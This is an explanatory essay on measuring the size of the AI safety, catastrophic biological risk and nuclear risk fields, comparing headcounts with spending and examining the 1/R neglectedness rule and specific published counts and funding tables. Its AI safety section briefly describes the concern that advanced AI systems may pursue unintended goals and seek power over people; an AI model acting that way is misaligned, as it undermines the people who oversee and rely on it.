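# Counting researchers and counting dollars as measures of field size in AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear risk

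## What is the size of a field, and why count it?

The size of a field is the amount of effort that people already put into a problem. Analysts usually give it as a number of workers or a sum of money per year. In discussions of global catastrophic risks, meaning events that could do lasting damage to civilisation as a whole, donors and people choosing careers take the figure as a sign of how neglected a risk is, and so of how much one more dollar or worker would add. They often compare advanced AI, pandemics and nuclear war in this way.

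AI safety is the effort to keep increasingly capable AI systems from causing catastrophes. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a guide by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, centres on the worry that such systems will pursue long-term goals their makers did not intend, and will seek power over people to reach them. Some of the field does technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or working out how they reach decisions. The rest works on governance, from companies' own safety policies to treaties.

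A global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR) is the risk of a biological event severe enough to threaten civilisation, such as an engineered pandemic. Gregory Lewis, who wrote an early profile of these risks for 80,000 Hours, set the threshold at roughly 10% of humanity dying. This excludes antimicrobial resistance, even though resistant infections kill 100 million people over 35 years in one worst-case model. Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness make up a much larger field, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, relatively few people in it work specifically on catastrophic risks.

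Organised work against nuclear war goes back to the 1950s. Nine states hold around 12,000 warheads, according to 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*. Governments pay for most of the work to reduce the danger, and much of that work aims to keep nuclear weapons from terrorists and more states. Outside government, a small number of researchers and campaigners work on arms control, accidental launch and nuclear winter. Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if soot from burning cities blocked out sunlight, and it could cause widespread famine.

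### Scale, neglectedness and solvability

Neglectedness means how few resources a problem receives, used as a guide to how much extra resources would achieve. It is one of three factors in a framework that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created and that 80,000 Hours later put into numbers. What a donor or job-seeker wants to know is how much good one extra unit of resources would do. That is hard to estimate directly, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks it into parts. *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do the most good they can with their time and money), gives the parts as ratios:

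- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra person or dollar.

Defined this way, neglectedness is simple arithmetic, since one recruit makes a field of 100 people 1% bigger and a field of 1,000 people 0.1% bigger, whatever the two fields do. How much progress that growth produces is an empirical question, which is covered by solvability. 80,000 Hours used to score solvability qualitatively, but *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains that it now means the share of the problem that doubling resources would solve. Anyone who recommends the smaller field on size alone therefore assumes that a 1% increase produces about as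 much progress in a large field as in a small one.

### Diminishing returns and the 1/R rule

We can expect this because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so later effort goes to worse ones. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination. Expanding coverage in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in 2025 money. Donors and agencies have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

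The simplest formula for this pattern makes progress grow with the logarithm of resources. If R is the resources a field has and k is a constant, then

progress = k × ln(R)

and one more unit of resources adds k × ln(R + 1) − k × ln(R), which is very nearly k/R. Leave out the constant and the value of one more unit is 1/R.

If two fields, one of 100 people and one of 1,000, work on equally large and equally solvable problems, and k is 1, a recruit adds about 0.01 units of progress in the smaller field and about 0.001 in the larger, a tenfold difference. The gap narrows when more people join. A hundred recruits would add 0.69 units in the smaller field and 0.095 in the larger, about a sevenfold difference. To gain 0.69 units, the larger field would also have to double, which takes 1,000 recruits. If the larger field's problem were ten times as large, a single recruit would do about equal good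 in either field.

*Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) introduced a series of essays that try to derive why returns to research would follow a logarithm rather than some other curve that flattens out. The argument assumes a field with many separate problems, whose difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and are unrelated to the value of solving them. Suppose ten of the problems take about 1 unit of effort each, ten take about 10 and ten take about 100. A field that solves the easiest first gets roughly the same benefit from each batch, but each batch takes ten times as much effort as the one before. A logarithm describes this pattern, in which equal multiples of effort bring equal gains. Cotton-Barratt found roughly the same pattern when people choose problems perfectly, by ratio of benefit to effort, and a somewhat gentler decline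 in returns when they choose with no information.

The derivation covers the middle of a field's life. Cotton-Barratt points out that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that returns may even increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. This is awkward because people use the rule mainly to recommend small fields.

A newcomer's impact also depends on the exact curve. According to *Pareto-distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treated returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but used a flatter curve for the charity evaluator GiveWell, on which the value of one more dollar is proportional to 1/R^0.375. If a field is ten times as large, a newcomer has about 2.4 times less impact on the flatter curve, compared with ten times less on the logarithmic one. The 1/R rule is a reasonable first guess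 when little else is known about a field, but a tenfold difference in size is weak evidence of a tenfold difference in impact.

The measured size of a field also depends on whether one counts this year's resources or all past resources. When Cotton-Barratt modelled a research problem with a single funder, the neglectedness term was one divided by all the resources ever invested. With other funders whose spending grew at a steady rate, it became one divided by this year's resources. By the essay's formula, a field whose spending grows 5% a year has accumulated about 21 times its current annual budget, while a field growing 50% a year has accumulated only three times, so two fields with identical budgets today could differ sevenfold in past effort. Published comparisons nearly always use annual figures, which make an old field such as nuclear risk look more neglected, relative to a young one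 such as AI safety, than a running total would.

### People, dollars and boundaries

R can stand for a headcount, a count of full-time equivalents (FTEs) or a dollar total. A headcount is the number of people working on a problem, under a stated rule for who counts. Many of these people also do other work, so careful counts use FTEs. One FTE is one person's full working time, so two people working half time make one FTE. A dollar total is yearly spending on the problem from stated sources, which may be governments, philanthropy, companies or a mix.

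Some analysts think a raw dollar total overstates the size of a field when most of the money serves other ends. They use their judgement to discount money poorly aimed at the catastrophic risk, which gives a figure for quality-adjusted spending. In its nuclear profile, for example, 80,000 Hours cut its guess at government spending tenfold and said it was "extremely uncertain" about the answer. Lewis described the equivalent step for biological risk as a "guesstimated quality adjustment". Such figures are useful as informed opinions, but they are not measurements of spending.

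Converting a field's headcount into its total budget requires two more figures. The full cost per worker is salary plus benefits, taxes, overheads and support for one FTE. The labour share is the fraction of a budget that pays for people rather than for equipment, stockpiles or computing. If every field had the same full cost per worker and the same labour share, ranking fields by headcount or by dollars would always give the same order.

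Headcounts and budgets can rank two fields in opposite orders, as an invented example shows. One field has 50 full-time people who run a network of sensors. At a full cost of $100,000 each, the staff cost $5 million a year, and the sensors cost another $95 million, so labour is 5% of spending. The second field has 500 people at the same cost each, who need little besides desks, so it spends $50 million a year in all. The sensor field has a tenth as many people as the other but spends twice as much. Under the 1/R rule, a student who looked up headcounts would therefore pick the sensor field as the more neglected, while a donor who looked up budgets would pick the other.

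Both counts also depend on where one draws the field's boundary. A narrow boundary includes only people or money aimed mainly at the catastrophic form of a risk, while a broad one includes any that plausibly affect it, whatever their purpose. Most of the difference is adjacent specialists, whose work is relevant to the catastrophic risk but who have another main job or aim, such as a hospital epidemiologist or an engineer who makes commercial AI models more reliable.

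In its own scores, 80,000 Hours usually counts only "direct effort", meaning work by groups consciously focused on the problem. It concedes that indirect effort can matter more. For instance, few institutes study how to prevent ageing, and most progress on it has probably come from general biomedical research. The defence of the narrow count is that the solvability score accounts for indirect effort, since doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if adjacent specialists have already tried many of the promising ideas. This defence fails when someone quotes a narrow headcount alone as evidence that a field is tiny, because they have not adjusted for solvability.

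The boundary of the field also has to match the boundary of the problem used to estimate scale. It would be a mistake, for example, to compare the harm from all pandemics with the few people who work on engineered ones. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated analyst could make a problem look more or less urgent simply by redefining it. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it.

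### Where the two counts came from

The early statements of the framework do not specify a unit for R. In *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, written when Coefficient Giving was still a project inside GiveWell, Karnofsky (2014) set out importance, tractability and "crowdedness" as criteria for choosing which American policy causes to fund. He split crowdedness into how much attention an issue gets, how much interest groups spend on it and how much philanthropists spend on it. He noted that an area could be crowded in one respect and empty in another, for example, with plenty of academic research but hardly any work in think tanks.

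For a funder, though, money was the natural measure. A GiveWell review (2014) measured the general study of global catastrophic risks by the budgets of the few small organisations in it. The same year Berger, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, compared nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI for the same funder and judged crowding mostly by philanthropic dollars. The choice of which dollars to count made a large difference, since biosecurity already had billions from the US government and almost nothing from foundations. Berger separated the two because governments and foundations face different incentives, and because a foundation might influence a much larger sum of government money.

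Coefficient Giving's older description of neglectedness singled out attention from "other major philanthropists", whereas its *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025) names donors, businesses and governments together. It still gives its examples in money, noting that cancer causes roughly eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis and gets about 100 times as much research funding.

People entered the count by way of career advice. 80,000 Hours has readers with working years to give as well as readers with money, and its framework accordingly lets the unit of resources be "a year of labour or a dollar of donations". Its scoring table sets the two side by side, with two points for every tenfold difference:

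| Neglectedness score | Direct annual spending | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1 million | 10 |
| 8 | $10 million | 100 |
| 6 | $100 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | $1 billion | 10,000 |
| 2 | $10 billion | 100,000 |

Every row implies the same exchange rate of $100,000 per person. If a field's staff and spending fall in different rows, 80,000 Hours says to use the lower score, reasoning that most of the resources must lie there. The invented sensor field would score 6 for its $100 million, although its 50 staff alone would put it between 8 and 10. The rule is easy to misapply, even for 80,000 Hours, whose text gives a 4 to its own example of a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, when the table gives 2.

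The 80,000 Hours problem profiles for the three risks use different measures of field size. The nuclear profile uses both dollars and people. It estimates spending, divides by a salary to get a rough headcount, and then looks separately at the staff of a few non-governmental organisations. The current pandemic profile summarises neglect entirely in dollars. For AI, *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023), written for 80,000 Hours and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an estimate in full-time equivalents (FTE), and the current AI profile uses only numbers of people. When Forum users debate whether AI safety is still neglected, some add up grants and others name the number of scientists they would want to see. A reader who uses the AI and pandemic profiles to see which field is smaller has to compare people with dollars.

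## How many people work on AI safety, and what is spent on it?

In its AI profile, 80,000 Hours says 1,100 people worked on AI safety in 2025. The number comes from Stephen McAleese, who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025 as an update to an earlier count. He listed the organisations in the field, estimated the full-time-equivalent staff at each, and added them up. Most of the disagreement about the total is over which organisations to include.

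### McAleese's counts of 2022 and 2025

In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, McAleese (2022) counted only people working to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably permanent. This left out work on the safety of self-driving cars and on bias in AI systems. McAleese read organisations' staff pages, asked people who worked there, counted people who had published on safety and looked at LinkedIn. The count came to 277 people in technical work and 86 in non-technical work, which covers governance, policy and research about the field itself. McAleese rounded these up to 300 and 100, for a total of 400.

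McAleese also gave a low and a high estimate for each organisation. DeepMind's estimate was 20 technical researchers, with a range of 5 to 60. Across the whole field, the low estimates add up to 140 and the high ones to 761. That range is too wide if the errors are independent, because some would cancel out, but about right if McAleese was consistently too strict or too generous about what counts as safety work.

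The 2025 lists are much longer. McAleese found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites, and describes the final figure for each as an intuitive guess. The technical list has 70 organisations, with 620 FTEs at those still active. The non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs. The total is 1,109 FTEs, which McAleese rounded to 1,100, this time without giving a range. The largest employers are the UK government's AI Security Institute on the technical list and the European AI Office on the non-technical list, with 50 FTEs each.

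McAleese estimated the number of people working on technical AI safety in each year since 2010 and fitted an exponential curve, which rises 21% a year. The estimates assume that every organisation had its 2025 size from the day it opened. The 2010 total therefore includes 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, which began that year, and the 2016 total includes 52 people at five groups that began in 2016. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the field, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high.

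Overestimating headcount in the early years makes growth look slower than it was. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 620 in 2025 is 35% a year, and growth from 277 in 2022 to 620 in 2025 is 31% a year. In 2022 McAleese had assumed instead that each organisation grew steadily from nothing, which gave growth of 28% a year. About 30% seems a better guess than 21%, at least for the organisations on the list.

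The 2022 list also includes a category that the 2025 list lacks. Of the 277 technical researchers counted in 2022, 80 came under "Other", a group of independent researchers, graduate students and trainees whom McAleese found by going through Alignment Forum authors (the forum is a site for technical writing on AI safety). If that category is excluded, the number of technical staff more than tripled, from 197 to 620, although the rounded totals show only a doubling.

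Part of the rise in the non-technical count from 86 to 489 probably comes from counting more kinds of work. Ten organisations on the 2025 list, with 107 FTEs in total, already existed in 2021 but are not on the 2022 list. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both work broadly on the social effects of AI. However, some of the ten may have started working on catastrophic risks since 2022.

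### Errors in the table and the staff of AI companies

The rows of the 2025 technical table add up to 649, but the total printed at the bottom is 645. The table also lists Apart Research, a nonprofit that organises research projects and hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. When a reader asked about this, McAleese called it a mistake and promised to remove a row. Removing one lowers the active technical total from 620 to either 610 or 580. The copy of the post on LessWrong, a related forum, lists 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, so the overall total is still about 1,100.

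The figures for AI companies could be further off. McAleese gives Anthropic 40 technical FTEs, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15. OpenAI had 20 in the 2022 count, which would mean its safety staff shrank while the company grew roughly tenfold. Readers were surprised by how low the numbers were, and one thought that DeepMind's team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese explained that the estimates came from the companies' research agendas and publications, and covered only teams working full-time on safety or on interpretability (the study of how models reach their decisions). McAleese conceded that the estimates could be too low because the companies had grown fast and other staff might work on safety some of the time.

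*Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column from March, drew on a tally of 373 people focused on making AI safe, or 3.4% of staff at the companies counted. OpenAI had roughly 200 of them, while xAI reportedly had two or three.

McAleese's two lists include only 110 people at AI companies, counting policy staff. Replacing them with Olson's 373 would raise the total for the field from about 1,100 to about 1,370. That is probably too high for a narrow definition of the field, because Olson's tally doesn't clearly define a safety role. It may include people who write policy or deal with abusive users as well as researchers who study whether a model will pursue unintended goals. For OpenAI, though, job titles alone probably can't explain the gap between 15 or 25 people and 200.

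### People outside AI safety organisations

The most serious objection to the 2025 count came from a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, who argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people who do AI safety work. Many academics work on safety more or less full-time without using the label or belonging to an organisation that does. Some employees of the listed organisations do other things, which causes some overcounting, but the critic expected the undercounting to be larger.

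For example, McAleese listed the reader's own group at 10 technical FTEs, while the reader put it at about 18. McAleese's 2022 count had put it at 25, with a range of 5 to 50. The reader also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list includes only one research group at a Chinese university, a 10-person group at Peking University.

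McAleese accepted the main point and agreed that the post used staff at AI safety organisations as a proxy for the field. Someone who thinks of themselves as a language-model researcher and splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods would not be counted. McAleese considered adding an "other" category, which would have restored something like the 2022 row, and asked readers to name missing organisations.

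Other corrections would lower the count. McAleese listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, at 25 non-technical FTEs. A researcher there said that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the most advanced AI, and expected the same problem at other broad institutes. Cutting the Leverhulme figure to a quarter would remove about 19 people, more than twice as many as the Berkeley correction would add.

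Conference papers give some idea of how much work a list of organisations misses. A group of researchers used a language model to identify AI safety papers, by title and abstract, among all those accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences. They found 48 for 2022, 744 for 2025 and 999 for 2026, with one of the three 2026 conferences still to come. They then searched the papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 954 papers from 2026 that they could search, 150 (about one in six) had such a link.

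The field is not necessarily six times as large as the organisations, because an author may spend a few weeks on a safety paper and the rest of the year on something else. The model also counted papers on topics such as adversarial robustness, which can have little connection to catastrophe. The researchers estimate that they missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. But the number of papers grew about fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's total tripled. Much of the growth seems to be in ordinary university departments, which the list covers poorly.

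Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. The 2025 post had raised the totals for earlier years, which suggested that McAleese tends to discover people several years after they start. If this pattern continues, the reader argued, the true technical total is 900 to 1,200, which is 50% to 100% above the current figure. McAleese replied that the old totals rose partly because of the new assumption that organisations never change size. This weakens the inference, because that part of the increase is not evidence that people are missing today.

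### From 300 people to "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours has published three estimates of how many people work on AI safety. The first, in 2022, was about 300, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. In December of that year it raised the figure to 400, with an interval of 200 to 1,000, and attributed the change to a better estimate rather than growth in the field.

The figure of 400 combines estimates from three methods. For technical research, a database of people at AI safety organisations gave an average estimate of 196 full-time equivalents. McAleese's 2022 lists, which used slightly different categories, gave 267. A third method, which added a share of academic research in computer science and elsewhere, gave 580. The geometric mean of the three (the cube root of their product) is about 312. For governance and strategy, the estimates were 151, 81 and 100, with a geometric mean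 of about 107. Together, the two means come to about 420, which rounds to 400.

All three methods were meant to count the people working directly on existential risk from AI in the same year, but their technical figures differed threefold. The method that covered universities gave the highest figure. 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, such as supporting the researchers, with an interval of 2 to 2,357. Including them would have tripled the estimated size of the field without adding any researchers.

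80,000 Hours now thinks even 1,100 may be an undercount, for the same reason the Berkeley researcher gave. It estimates that "a few thousand" people work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on systems that seek power. Qureshi's February 2026 article for 80,000 Hours, *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, repeats the estimate and compares it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. The comparison is a little unfair because it sets people who focus on one group of risks against an organization's entire staff. Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours reached its figure.

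If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the estimate has grown tenfold since early 2022. The increase from 300 to 400 came from a better estimate of the same field. The increase from 400 to 1,100 was mostly growth, though longer lists also contributed. The increase from 1,100 to 3,000 came from including people who aren't on the lists and people working on risks that the 2022 figure may have left out. Growth therefore accounts for a factor of less than three, and changes in how people were counted and who was included account for the rest. The field may well have had more than 1,000 people in 2022 by the standard that gives 3,000 now.

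There does not seem to be a full headcount for 2026. A review of hiring in the field, posted on the Forum that spring, included one in a list of things its author wanted someone to publish. The review forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish technical research fellowships during 2026, roughly twice McAleese's total for the entire field. These are mostly short programmes for people at the start of their careers, and some people take more than one. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but it is probably better at placing people than most. If only a quarter of the 2026 fellows found work in the field, they would add 500 to 625 people, increasing its size by about half in one year.

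### Spending from 2020 to 2026

The 80,000 Hours profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022) estimated spending on reducing the worst risks from AI at around $50 million in 2020, when companies spent billions on making AI more capable.

Forum users estimated 2022 spending at $200 million to $300 million by adding up grants. The lower figure included about $65 million from Coefficient Giving and $100 million from the philanthropic arm of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed that November. It also included a guess of $50 million for the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. A Coefficient Giving employee then argued that the funder's share should be closer to $115 million, because much of its spending on building a community of people concerned about the long-term future also served AI safety. The employee chose to count 75% of that spending, more or less arbitrarily,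 and thought anything from 50% to 100% was reasonable. Counting this spending adds about $50 million, which is half of the difference between the lower and higher totals.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete recent figures. Manifund, an online grants platform, last updated it on 1 November 2026. The bottom row of the table below adds up the bulletin's entries.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 |
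|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Sum | $566 million | $1.85 billion |

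These sums are somewhat high. The 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers two of its funds, one of which, at $85 million, supports work on global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. That description does not mention policy work, so it may be too narrow. The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is its whole budget, of which about $29 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Some money also appears twice because Coefficient Giving funds other grantmakers on the list. A fair estimate of philanthropic funding in 2025 is $500 million to $570 million, about 70% of it from Coefficient Giving.

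The 2026 column is a forecast, and some of its figures are weakly supported. Longview's $200 million was a target in hiring materials since taken down. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers its other causes, such as animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity, but by November it had not published a list of them. But Coefficient Giving says it is on track to commit over $1 billion to its AI safety portfolio this year, and it committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. If all the other forecasts were halved, the total would still be above $1.4 billion.

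Very little of this funding comes from people newly worried about AI. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had been in the field for a long time and were giving more.

Money committed in one year can also be spent over several. Coefficient Giving says it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counted in the year they are committed, these grants add $138 million to the total, but they pay for about $58 million of work a year. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, must also take time to spend, since the organisation still has to hire most of its staff. Researchers are therefore likely to receive well below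 $1.85 billion in 2026, and more in 2027 and 2028 than new commitments in those years would suggest.

### Governments and AI companies

Dividing Manifund's $566 million by McAleese's headcount would not give the cost of an AI safety worker, because Manifund's table covers philanthropy, whereas the headcount includes governments and AI companies. The British, European and American government bodies on the 2025 lists have 135 FTEs in total. Together with the 110 people at AI companies, they make up 22% of the headcount, or over a third if Olson's figure for the companies is more accurate. The $566 million does not include the salaries or computing of either group.

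Government spending is easier to see in grant programmes than in the running costs of government institutes. Manifund mentions the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders, so the pool is only partly public money and overlaps with the table. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million per project for a year of work on interpretability, control and similar topics. In October 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing that it valued at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That comes to $50 million a year, as much as total spending on the worst AI risks in 2020, but none of it pays for researchers.

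No good estimate of what companies spend on their own safety teams has followed the $50 million guess for 2022. These teams' staff are among the best paid in the field and use a lot of computing, so even a few hundred people could add a significant sum compared with the philanthropic total. It is also hard to decide which costs to count, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests is both safety work and part of making a product to sell.

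### How fast people and money have grown

Counting people and counting dollars give similar estimates of how much less neglected AI safety became between 2022 and 2025. McAleese's headcount tripled, from 363 to 1,109. Excluding the guess for company teams from the 2022 figures, philanthropic funding grew from between $150 million and $250 million to between $500 million and $570 million, a two- to fourfold increase.

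Funding commitments in 2026 look set to be about three times those of 2025, while the workforce would grow by only half, even on the generous guess about fellowships. Under the 1/R rule, an extra dollar would do a third as much good as a year earlier, and an extra worker two thirds as much. The gap is narrower for now because multi-year grants are spent slowly, and some of the money will buy computing instead of hiring anyone. But Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, already reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says that staff time is the main limit on its own impact.

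## How many people work on catastrophic biological risk, and what is spent on it?

The two recent counts of people who work full-time on the worst biological risks, fewer than 100 and about 160, both come from Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team. The largest estimate of spending, $130 billion a year, covers almost everything that governments, companies and charities do about disease outbreaks. Several smaller estimates differ mainly in how much general work on infectious disease they include.

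### Fewer than 100 people, or about 160

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the team, gave the lower number in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in August 2025 and released that October. Explaining the choice to work on biology instead of AI, Snyder-Beattie said that "fewer than 100 people" worked full-time on strategies that would cover the worst cases. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, added in a written summary that many critical projects had only a handful of full-time workers or none. Snyder-Beattie did not explain the number, which is probably an insider's impression rather than a count.

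In May 2026 another member of the team posted a count of about 160 on the Effective Altruism Forum. This one came with a rule for whom to include. It covered people whose full-time job is to reduce existential risk from biology, which the author treated in practice as the risk of everyone dying. It excluded people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps somewhat but is not aimed directly at the problem. Staff at organisations focused on extinction risk counted even if they cared more about the other benefits of their work. The author called the count rough and did not publish a list of names.

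Extinction is a much stricter threshold than the 10% death toll Lewis used in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, so someone could work on a GCBR in Lewis's sense and not be counted among the 160.

*GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025), a newsletter for the field, gives some idea of who the 160 might be. It has news from 17 organisations. Some are specialised, such as SecureBio, which builds systems to detect new pathogens and tests what AI models know about biology. Others have much wider aims, such as CEPI, a global partnership that develops vaccines, and the United Nations' institute for disarmament research. According to one job advert, the head of the biology programme at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, supervised nine people, which makes a team of ten. Seventeen teams of that size would have 170 members,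 so a total of about 160 is believable, but it could change a lot depending on how one large body like CEPI was counted.

The two counts are nine months apart, and the second is at least 60% higher, partly because the field grew. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that SecureBio's AI team tripled during 2025. *GCBR Organization Updates, June 2026* (2026) reports that a project that looks for new pathogens in nasal swabs made five hires in the first half of 2026. In November 2025, a founder of the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, a local group that runs talks and reading groups, became its first full-time employee. The founder had been running it alongside another job and so would not have met the rule a month earlier.

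The hires with known numbers total fewer than ten, but the two counts differ by at least 60. Most likely, the field grew and the second count was also broader, because it included everyone at a focused organisation, while Snyder-Beattie had particular strategies in mind. The two counts therefore don't give a reliable growth rate.

Both numbers also come from people who were recruiting. Snyder-Beattie was hiring for several roles, and the May 2026 post listed ten projects that needed leaders. This does not make the counts wrong, and a team that funds much of the field is well placed to know who works in it. But the team probably knows its own grantees better than it knows government scientists or researchers in China, so the total is more likely to be too low than too high.

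The same post says that only about 10 people work full-time on mirror life. Mirror bacteria would be made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary cells, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made one yet. According to 80,000 Hours, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror bacteria themselves, warned in December 2024 that such bacteria could cause a global catastrophe. If only about 10 people work on the problem full-time, most of the 38 must have had other jobs. Yet Snyder-Beattie thinks that scientists' near-unanimous agreement not to build mirror bacteria has cut the risk by a factor of two to four. Much of the progress on this risk has therefore come from people whom a full-time headcount leaves out.

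A broad headcount is hundreds of times larger than a narrow one. Leader's Edge (2025), a trade magazine, reported that the US federal bodies with a role in biodefence employed tens of thousands of people in 2024.

### How a forum post arrived at $130 billion

A contractor for Coefficient Giving produced the $130 billion estimate in about 40 hours and posted it on the Forum in spring 2024. 80,000 Hours now quotes it in the summary of its pandemic profile. The contractor defined biosecurity loosely, as work to prevent disease outbreaks or limit their effects. That includes influenza, and also antimicrobial resistance, which Lewis had ruled out as a catastrophic risk.

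About 34 of the 40 hours went into finding out what foundations spend. The contractor searched Google for terms such as "bioterrorism" and "disease surveillance" together with words such as "grant" and "foundation", and noted every foundation in the first five to ten pages of results. The contractor found more foundations on the websites of well-known biosecurity organisations, then used annual reports and grant databases to set lower and upper bounds for each foundation's yearly spending. The lower bound used a strict definition of relevant grants, and the upper bound used a broad one.

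Some of these ranges are very wide. CEPI's runs from $27 million to $327 million because part of its money comes from the Gates Foundation and may already be counted in the total. The lower bounds add up to about $780 million and the upper bounds to $1.6 billion, with a midpoint of $1.2 billion. The Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation, CEPI and the Novo Nordisk Foundation account for more than 80% of the midpoint.

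As a cross-check, the contractor estimated all philanthropy for public health, averaging five rough methods to get about $130 billion a year. This matches the final world total only by coincidence. If 1% of that philanthropy went to biosecurity, foundations would spend $1.3 billion a year on it. The contractor treated that as an upper bound, averaged it with the $780 million estimate, and settled on about $1 billion.

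The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the 1% was a guess based on British and American budgets and the five methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of more than six. A reader's comment is more reassuring. The reader, who had worked on a database of research funding, compared the two lists and found only a few funders missing.

The world total came out of the same kind of calculation:

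- By the contractor's figures, governments spend $7.7 trillion a year on public health.
- Roughly 1% of that goes to biosecurity. This would be $77 billion, but the contractor put it at about $100 billion.
- Public health spending from all sources is 1.27 times what governments spend, and 1.27 × $100 billion is about $130 billion.

This figure is a percentage of health spending, not a sum of the world's biosecurity budgets, and the percentage was based partly on a mistake. The contractor had treated a five-year White House request for $88.2 billion as one year of American biosecurity spending. A reader pointed this out and suggested using estimates by the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank. The contractor changed the American figure to $24.3 billion for 2023, described the $100 billion for governments as an upper bound, and said the true amount could be half that or less. But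 the $130 billion stayed in the post, and most people who see it quoted will not see the correction.

The contractor assumed that the United States accounts for about a third of government health spending worldwide. With the corrected figure, the government total for biosecurity would be about $73 billion if all other governments devoted the same share of their health budgets to it as the United States does. If they devoted half that share, which seems more realistic, the total would be about $49 billion. Multiplying by 1.27 gives a world total of $62 billion to $93 billion.

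This is still within the contractor's margin of error, a factor of two or three with 70% confidence. The margin rose to a factor of about five once the contractor allowed for doubt about what counts as biosecurity.

### The 4% for catastrophic risks

The contractor also estimated how foundations divide their money, assuming that each large funder spends equally on each of its main areas. By this estimate, $42 million, or about 4% of philanthropic spending, went to priorities for catastrophic biological risk. This fell to $38 million, or 3.6%, after a reader found an error in the weights. The calculation supports the 4% only as a share of philanthropic spending, though at one point the post calls it a share of all biosecurity spending, which would be more than $5 billion.

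The original $42 million is almost exactly the combined biosecurity spending of four funders: Coefficient Giving ($30 million), Effective Giving ($10 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($1.7 million) and Founders Pledge ($1 million). The percentage therefore depends on who gave the money rather than what it paid for. All biosecurity spending by these four counts in full, while a Gates Foundation grant for technology to make vaccines more quickly doesn't count at all, even if the technology would help against an engineered pandemic.

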